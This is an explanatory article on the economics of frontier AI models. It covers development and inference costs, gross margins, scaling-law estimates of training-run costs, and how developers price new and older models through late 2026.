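# The economics of frontier AI models: training costs, the prices of new and old models, and the pressure to keep releasing

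## How do companies that build frontier models spend and earn their money?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at the time of its release. The companies that build these models sell access to them, both to people who type questions into an app and to businesses that use them for work such as programming or accounting. A company spends a lot of money building a model before it can sell access to it, and then a little more each time the model handles a request. Whether the company makes a profit depends on whether customers spend enough to cover both costs, and on how soon a better model comes along.

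As of December 2026, the leading sellers are American. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. It took about half of the $6.6 billion a month that 34 AI startups were earning together, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Google makes the Gemini models and can pay for them out of its advertising and cloud businesses. It also supplies computing to its competitor Anthropic, owns a stake in it and resells its models, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

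Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models and, with the right hardware, run or sell them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### One model, from experiments to replacement

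A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the model performs well. Nobody knows in advance which design or mixture of data will work best, so researchers start by training many smaller models and comparing them. The company pays for chips, data and salaries at this stage, including for runs that fail. The new model earns nothing yet, so money comes in only from investors and from models already on sale.

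In the next step, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts which piece of text comes next in an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a small correction of its parameters. This occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and the company pays for the chips and their electricity. Engineers measure the work as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

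A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant, so the company uses reinforcement learning to turn it into one. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and an automatic test or a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. The model still earns no revenue at this stage, while the company pays for more computing, much of it to generate the attempts, and for people to design the tasks and tests.

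The final training run, which consists of pretraining and reinforcement learning, produces the released model. Research compute is all the computing a company uses to develop models, including the final run, experiments and failed runs. People who quote "the cost of training" a model may mean the cost of either one, and the two can differ greatly.

After testing, the company releases the model and starts to earn money from it. It also starts paying for inference, which means running the trained model to answer users' requests. Selling the model also costs money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, slightly more than the $3.15 billion it spent on personnel, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

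Eventually a successor replaces the model as the company's main product, and the model's commercial lifetime ends. The company may keep selling the older model to customers who have built their software around it. This brings in some revenue, but it uses chips that could serve the new model. None of the money spent on training comes back, since a finished training run has no resale value. By this time the company has long been paying for the successor's experiments and training. A frontier developer is nearly always earning from one model while spending on the next, and its accounts combine the two.

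### A fixed cost and a cost per request

Developing a model is a fixed cost, which stays the same whether customers send a thousand requests or a hundred billion. Inference is a variable, or marginal, cost because each request uses chip time, and twice as many requests need roughly twice as much.

If a model costs *F* to develop, and an average request sells for *p* and costs *c* to answer, the company has made *N*(*p* − *c*) − *F* after *N* requests. It breaks even when *N* = *F*/(*p* − *c*). For example, if development costs $1 billion, a request sells for 10 cents and answering it costs 6 cents, the company keeps 4 cents per request and needs 25 billion requests to break even. If answering costs 1.5 cents, it needs fewer than 12 billion. If a rival's better model draws the customers away before then, the company loses the part of the development cost it has not yet recovered.

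Ordinary software also has a large fixed cost, but supplying it to each additional customer costs very little. A spreadsheet program takes years of programmers' wages to write, but each further copy costs almost nothing, and the buyer's own computer does the work. Even when the program runs on the seller's servers, one more user adds very little to the seller's costs. The seller can therefore charge a flat fee regardless of how much each customer uses the product. The maker of a frontier model has to take usage into account, because a customer who sends ten times as many requests costs about ten times as much to serve.

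A cloud company that downloads an open-weight model pays for inference but not for development, so it can sell access at a price just above the inference cost, *c*, and still profit. The developer has to recover the development cost, *F*, some other way.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers for which it could find figures. The figures cover different periods, so the shares of spending are easier to compare than the totals.

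| Developer and period | Revenue | Total spending | Research compute | Inference | Staff and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' share-listing documents. Those for Anthropic come from press reports of its own projections. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, though the revenue figure was close to the $4.585 billion that Anthropic later disclosed. All three companies spent more on developing models than on serving them. Z.ai spent about twenty times as much on development, as one would expect of a company that has to pay for research before it has many customers.

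Small developers also face the fixed cost, and those that spend less on it risk falling behind. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The fixed cost also rises from one generation of models to the next, with training costs growing about 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

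### Tokens, metered use and subscriptions

Sellers charge for the use of a model by the token, a unit of text. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word may be several. The list price is the published price per million tokens. It is usually lower for input (the text a customer sends) than for output (the text the model generates), because chips can process input tokens together but have to generate output tokens one at a time.

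If a model's list price is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a customer who sends it a 10,000-token report and gets back a 2,000-token summary pays 10 cents. The input costs 10,000 × $5 / 1,000,000, or 5 cents, and the output costs 2,000 × $25 / 1,000,000, also 5 cents. A conversation costs more than its visible text alone would, because the software normally resends the earlier exchange with each new message, and the customer pays for that text again as input.

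Businesses mostly pay per use. Pay-per-use sales brought in about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This revenue rises with use, so it keeps pace with the cost of inference. But it can also disappear quickly, because many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has begun offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

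A subscription is a flat fee, usually monthly, for use up to some limit. The company earns the same fee from each subscriber on a plan, however much it costs to serve them. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and an average request costs the company 6 cents to answer. The fee covers about 333 requests a month, or 11 a day. The company loses money on subscribers who make more requests than that, which is why plans have limits. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* lists low-cost consumer subscriptions among the most heavily subsidised products in the industry. Companies also offer free accounts, with tighter limits, in the hope that some users will upgrade.

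Chinese developers depend less on either method. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes a market in which vendors earn from cloud platforms, project contracts and the sale of computing, and give models away or sell them cheaply to win customers. Open weights suit this market because a free model can still bring paying users to its maker's cloud. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that open models speed up the low-cost use of AI in Chinese factories and logistics. That may help Chinese industry, but it does not by itself repay the company that trained the model.

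### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays the direct cost of serving customers. For a model developer, that cost is mostly inference. A request that sells for 10 cents and costs 6 cents to answer has a gross margin of 40%.

Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024, when it spent $1.94 for every dollar it took in, to about 40% in 2025, according to Axios. Newer figures came out when the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, in October 2026. Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin of about 85%, which matches the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

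Anthropic could not have a margin near 85% in 2026 if it lost money on its typical request. Axios's claim, made before the prospectus appeared, that AI developers lose money on every complex query therefore cannot be true of Anthropic in general. It may well be true of heavy users on flat fees.

Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing models, so a company with a high gross margin can still lose money. Anthropic also uses a ratio that includes this cost. It divides its revenue by everything it spends on compute and infrastructure, including research, and calls the result compute efficiency. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that this ratio was below 1 at the end of 2025 and reached 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and compute cost $5.6 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, warns against treating the ratio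 as a measure of gross margin, because it includes spending unrelated to answering customers' requests. Doing so would give a margin of 52% and make serving customers look far more expensive than it is.

### Why not stop?

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen. If the $2.4 billion cost of serving tokens was all compute, about $6.5 billion went to other uses, presumably mostly developing models. The company made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months. Without the $6.5 billion, it would have made an operating profit of nearly $6 billion, before any saving on researchers' salaries.

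This calculation is crude because it ignores contracts that oblige the company to pay for computing whether or not it uses it, and it assumes that customers would stay. Later results give some reason to doubt that assumption. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of its rivals, but allows that the season and customers' worries about data retention may have contributed. One quarter with several possible causes is thin evidence, and 47% growth in three months is still fast. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals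 unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, which would mean doing more development.

A company in this position keeps most of the revenue from its models after paying to run them for customers. Why would it keep spending on new models when it could live on the income from its existing ones?

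## How fast does the cost of training grow, and why?

Companies keep paying to develop new models because a better model can win customers, and training with more compute is a dependable way to get one. But each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that wants steady progress has to keep multiplying its spending.

### Why better models take more compute

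Researchers measure how well a model predicts text during pretraining by its loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its error on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69; at 10%, the error is about 2.30. The loss is the average error over many tokens of text the model has not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction.

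*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that, across a wide range of model sizes, the loss fell smoothly as training compute *C* increased, roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05. To cut the loss by 10%, a developer therefore has to multiply compute by (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8.2. A second 10% cut multiplies compute by 8.2 again, to about 68 times the original amount. If the original run cost $10 million and the price of computing stayed the same, the next would cost about $82 million and the one after that about $680 million.

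Small reductions in loss can matter a great deal. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That is only 8% lower, yet GPT-4 was far more capable. Because the curve is smooth, a developer can also fit it to small, cheap runs before committing to a large one. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

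Later work has superseded the exponent of 0.05. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind trained the paper's model, Chinchilla, with a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model Gopher and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used about the same compute and performed better. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the loss has a floor that no amount of compute can lower, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. By their figures, doubling the compute removes about a tenth of the loss above the floor. That part made up only about an eighth of Chinchilla's loss, so each doubling brings a small gain, and the next gain requires another doubling.

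Both formulas describe pretraining only. Since 2024 developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's answers without making it a better predictor of text. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o to reason at length. This extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On a test of very hard science questions, o1 scored 77% against GPT-4o's 48%, although some of the gain came from letting o1 generate more text before it answered. Spending the same compute on further pretraining would have changed GPT-4o's score very little.

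Gains this cheap cannot last long. According to the same essay, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training that starts with a tenth of pretraining's compute catches up within half a year. After that, it can grow only as fast as the company's whole budget.

### What one training run costs

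A company can use the same chips again after a training run ends, so anyone who wants to know what the run cost has to decide how much of the chips' price to count. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each run for the value that its chips lost while they were working on it. They calculated the cost as follows:

1. Find the price of each chip, including its share of the server that holds it and of the network that connects the servers.
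2. Reduce that price for age. Better chips keep appearing, so Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year. A chip that is a year old when training starts counts at 72% of its price.
3. Multiply this starting value by the time that all the chips together spent on the run, in years, and by 0.32, the annual rate at which they lose value. (The rate is higher than 28% because it applies to a value that shrinks during the year.)
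4. Add the cost of electricity, including the power for cooling.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip is worth $30,000 at the start. Together, the chips run for 21.6 million hours, or about 2,466 years. If each year of use costs 32% of a chip's starting value, the hardware cost is 2,466 × $30,000 × 0.32, or about $24 million. If each chip, with its server and cooling, draws one kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds $1.7 million. The run costs less than $26 million, although the company needs $300 million worth of hardware.

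GPT-4 cost about $40 million by this method and Google's Gemini Ultra about $30 million, the two most expensive runs Cottier and colleagues found. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. As a check, they also multiplied each run's chip-hours by the price of renting such chips from cloud companies, which roughly doubled the average estimate. They expected that method to overstate what large developers pay, since these companies usually own their chips or negotiate private rates.

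Neither method includes the researchers. For GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two older models, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of the whole development project. They assumed that experiments and failed attempts brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. For staff, they counted the contributors named on each model's research paper and estimated how much of their working time went into the model and how much they earned, with a median of $330,000 a year. The shares varied from model to model:

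| Part of the development cost | Share across the four models |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff, including company shares | 29–49% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest costs were AI chips and staff, at tens of millions of dollars each. Other server components made up 15–22% of the cost, and the network between servers 9–13%. Staff pay is the least certain part of the estimate because much of it was in company shares, which were hard to value. Excluding shares, staff made up 19–33% of the cost.

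Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 41 models, counting only the hardware and energy for the final training run. Each model was among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. The cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Growth was close to threefold a year without the models that Google trained on its own chips. Google does not sell those chips, so the researchers had to estimate what they cost to make.

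They then projected the trend forward from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Over those 3.8 years, growth of 2.4-fold a year would raise GPT-4's $40 million to $1.1 billion. The two ends of the confidence interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion. Some people in the industry expected costs to rise sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

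### How better chips hold down the cost

The cost of a run is the number of operations it takes, divided by the number of operations that a dollar buys. The growth rates are related in the same way:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Costs have grown more slowly than compute because AI chips' performance per dollar has also improved, by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.5-fold.

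Chip performance per dollar improves unevenly from year to year. It hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A company that trains a large model just before such a switch pays much more per operation than one that trains just after it.

Epoch AI found that compute grew fivefold a year, while Cottier and colleagues found that cost grew 2.4-fold. Together, these rates imply that a dollar bought 2.1 times as many operations each year, but Cottier and colleagues assumed an improvement of only about 1.4 times. Their figure for chips left out the gains from calculating with less precise numbers, which may explain part of the gap. The two rates also describe different models. The cost rate covers many kinds of models up to the end of 2023, including image generators and game-playing systems, while the compute rate covers only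 the five largest language models at any time since 2020. For the same reason, the difference between 2.4 and 3.5 does not prove that costs have begun to rise faster.

If costs had grown 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the most expensive training run at the start of 2027 would cost about $4.7 billion, more than four times the forecast by Cottier and colleagues. Developers do not publish what their runs cost, and most also keep the number of operations secret, though Anthropic revealed some information about its runs in December 2026.

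### Anthropic's smaller training runs

Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods of designing and training models) has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

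Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million to $210 million. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can carry out about 10^15 operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. If it averages 40% of that speed, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. Newer chips should do the same work for less, but reinforcement learning could make the run considerably more expensive, because chips work far below their top speed while they generate text one token at a time.

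Even at several times this price, such a run would cost less than the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues forecast. The forecast could still be right, because it concerned the most expensive announced model from any company. Anthropic's own largest models may also have cost more. backslashN (2026) discussed the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that it covers only "most" of the year's models. Mythos and Fable, the most capable Claude models, could therefore have used more than 10^26 operations.

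Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who also worked on the 2020 scaling study, said on the day of the disclosure that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, other companies need larger runs to get equally good models, and the Claude figures are a poor guide to what those companies spend.

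Algorithmic progress includes choosing better training text, designing models so that each token passes through only some of the parameters, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. But distillation requires a large model that somebody has already paid to train, and Epoch AI notes that counts of training compute usually leave out the teacher. They also usually leave out the compute that developers use to write artificial training text or to build the models that grade answers. A small final training run can therefore depend on a lot of spending elsewhere.

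*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress overall improves efficiency about sixfold a year, so matching an existing model a year later takes about a sixth of the compute. Few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so the paper uses the benchmarks they have in common to place every model on a single scale of ability. Since training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, better methods and more compute would contribute about equally to progress across the industry. Kaplan's description of algorithmic progress as dominant is a stronger claim, and may fit Anthropic better than its competitors.

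Any estimate of efficiency gains depends on which models researchers compare. Some developers have made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute. If one of their models is the baseline, the next company to match it with less compute will seem to have made a great leap in efficiency, even if it used methods that others already knew.

### What OpenAI's loss figures add

Two weeks earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist had published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve.

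METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the pretraining loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend lines, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

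OpenAI reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news. A model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 40% at GPT-4's loss of 0.91, and about 47% at 0.76. With the 2020 exponent, this improvement would take about 37 times as much compute. That exponent describes older methods and a different kind of text, so the true multiple may be quite different. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, though Raschka wanted it plotted against training compute. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from spending more and how much from better training.

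One explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 similarly. The loss figures fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

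Anthropic's figures suggest that catching up is only part of the explanation. Its loss kept falling before 2026, so it had less catching up to do. Yet according to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. McCandlish suggests that progress may speed up more widely, even if training runs do not grow much, because AI systems are beginning to do more of the research into better training methods.

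The chart may also exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the acceleration. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort comparisons with GPT-4 but could hardly explain a jump in 2026.

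Customers got better models even while pretraining loss barely fell. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for more than a year of that faster period. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly improved the models' scores on the index and left the loss almost unchanged.

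In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell sharply at OpenAI, but METR found no matching jump in the index or in a similar measure of its own. Its researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens to work through a problem. A model that is good at this can score highly on tests even if its pretraining has improved little. A developer therefore has several ways to improve its product, and the growth of pretraining compute alone does not show how much it is spending on them.

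### Cheaper to match, dearer to lead

Better methods and better chips reduce the cost of training a model with a given level of ability. Yet developers spend more on each new frontier model, because they use the savings to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. A company that doubles its efficiency can train the same model for half the money, or spend the same amount as before on a model that would previously have taken twice the compute. If it chooses the cheaper model while its rivals train better ones, it falls behind.

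At published growth rates, the cost of training the newest frontier model rises quickly while the cost of matching an existing one falls. Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million to train today. If better methods cut the compute needed to match it sixfold a year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, matching it a year from now would cost about $11 million, a ninth as much. Over the same year, the cost of training the newest frontier model would grow 3.5-fold, to $350 million.

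| Time from today | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $100 million |
| One year | $11 million | $350 million |
| Two years | $1.3 million | $1.2 billion |

After two years, the frontier developer uses about 25 times as many operations as today, and each operation achieves as much as 36 do today. The new model is as good as one trained using today's methods with about 900 times today's compute.

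The middle column probably makes matching an old model look too easy. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design improves efficiency by only 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. A company that uses the new methods to build a cheap copy of an old model works at a smaller scale, so it may get only part of the saving leading developers get.

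The table also leaves out the cost of the experiments that lead to better methods. A company that later copies the methods from published papers or open-weight models avoids much of this expense.

### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. About $2 billion went to inference and about $5 billion to research and training. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

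Final runs may take an even smaller share at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company spent roughly $6.5 billion on compute and infrastructure beyond the cost of serving customers. A training run of 10^26 operations, at the $140 million to $210 million estimated above, would be only 2–3% of that, and ten such runs would be no more than a third. The rest presumably went mostly to experiments, failed runs and models not yet released, although Anthropic's largest models may also have taken a substantial share.

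Experiments grow more expensive as the models do. Davidson explains that some methods work well only at large scale, so a small test can lead researchers to reject a good idea or accept a bad one. To show how a method will behave in the final training run, experiments have to grow with that run. Staff who use AI systems to help with research can also try more ideas, and each idea takes compute to test.

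Total spending on compute is growing at least as fast as the estimated cost of single training runs. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. These totals include inference, so part of the growth comes from serving more customers. The cost of developing models could be growing faster or more slowly than the total.

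Some of this spending is hard to cut at short notice because developers reserve computing capacity through long-term contracts. The spending also can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than that by taking capacity from other companies, which own or rent most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers together, including those at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the total. As their share rises, taking capacity from others will get harder, and their growth will depend more on how quickly manufacturers can produce new chips.

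## What do companies charge for their newest models and for older ones?

Developers keep most of their costs secret but publish their prices, so anyone can compare what a company charges for a million tokens from its newest model with the price of its earlier ones.

### List prices since GPT-4

The table gives standard launch prices per million tokens for requests of ordinary length. It leaves out the separate reasoning models that OpenAI sold in 2024 and 2025, such as o3.

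| Launched | Model | Input | Output | Compared with predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | Much more (GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2) |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | Less |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | Less |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 | Much more |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | Much less |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | More |
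| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | More |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | More |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 20% less |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 | Same |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 | $75 | Same |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 | Two thirds less |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | Same |
| By October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 20% less |
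| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | New line, twice the price of Opus |
| By October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | Same |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $10 | More (output only) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $2 | $12 | More |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | Same |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | $2, then $4 from December | $10, then $20 | Slightly less, then more |

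OpenAI's input price fell from $30 with GPT-4 to $1.25 with GPT-5, with GPT-4.5 the only exception. It then rose to $1.75 with GPT-5.2 and $2.50 with GPT-5.4, according to March 2026 figures from UsagePricing, a website that tracks list prices. GPT-6 Astra started at $10, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, eight times the price of GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. In November, OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6 Astra's successor, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

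Part of the rise occurred because OpenAI's flagship is now Astra, which belongs to a new, more expensive tier. Less than three weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of the GPT-5.6 model it replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Customers who moved from GPT-5.4 paid less per token if they chose GPT-6 Sol, but four times as much for input if they chose Astra.

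Anthropic also added a more expensive line with Fable 5, which launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8. It still cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had not opened to the general public, according to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*. The price of Opus models stayed the same from Opus 4.5 through Opus 5, according to eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, and fell with Opus 5.5.

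Google sold Gemini 4 Argon at an introductory price for two months and then doubled the price on 1 December, as it had announced in advance, according to *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026). The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in price in January 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Argon's regular price is twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro for input and two thirds higher for output, although Argon was slightly cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro at launch.

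Competitors often charge identical prices. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's price lists. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all cost $2 for input and $10 for output. The companies run different models, partly on different chips, so their costs are unlikely to match this closely. They probably consider one another's prices when setting their own.

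In March 2026 May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that model developers would raise prices once they went public "because they have to". The most expensive models from OpenAI and Google now cost more than they did then, but Anthropic's Opus costs less. The price of a given ability has kept falling, because each company's cheaper models can now do what only its flagship could do before.

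### What happens to a price after a successor arrives

A model usually keeps its price after its maker releases a better one. In March 2026, UsagePricing still listed GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the price OpenAI had set for an updated version in August 2024. GPT-5 was better and cost half as much for input. GPT-5.2 also kept its price of $1.75 and $14 until at least October 2026, according to OpenAI's rate card for business customers, so its output cost 40% more than output from the much newer GPT-6 Sol.

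The gap was wider at Anthropic, whose *Pricing* page still listed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at $15 for input and $75 for output in October 2026, nearly four times the price of Opus 5.5. Older models can also be cheaper. In May 2026, Google charged $1.25 for input to Gemini 2.5 Pro and $2 for input to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had not cut the older model's price, which had been $1.25 from the start.

Companies probably gain little from cutting the price of an older model. Customers who care most about price can switch to a newer model that is better and cheaper. Those who stay have often built software around the old model and would have to retest that software if they switched. A lower price would therefore bring in few new customers and reduce what the company earns from existing ones.

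The best-known exception is OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model launched in April 2025 at $10 for input and $40 for output. On 10 June, OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, to $2 and $8. OpenAI said it had made the software that runs o3 more efficient and had not changed the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, retested o3 and found no difference in its performance.

OpenAI cut o3's price two months before GPT-5 came out, so it was not discounting a model it had already replaced. More efficient software made the cut possible, and competition is a likely reason OpenAI passed on the savings instead of keeping them as profit. Google was selling Gemini 2.5 Pro at an eighth of o3's original input price and a quarter of its output price. After the cut, o3 followed the usual pattern and still cost $2 for input and $8 for output in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 came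 out.

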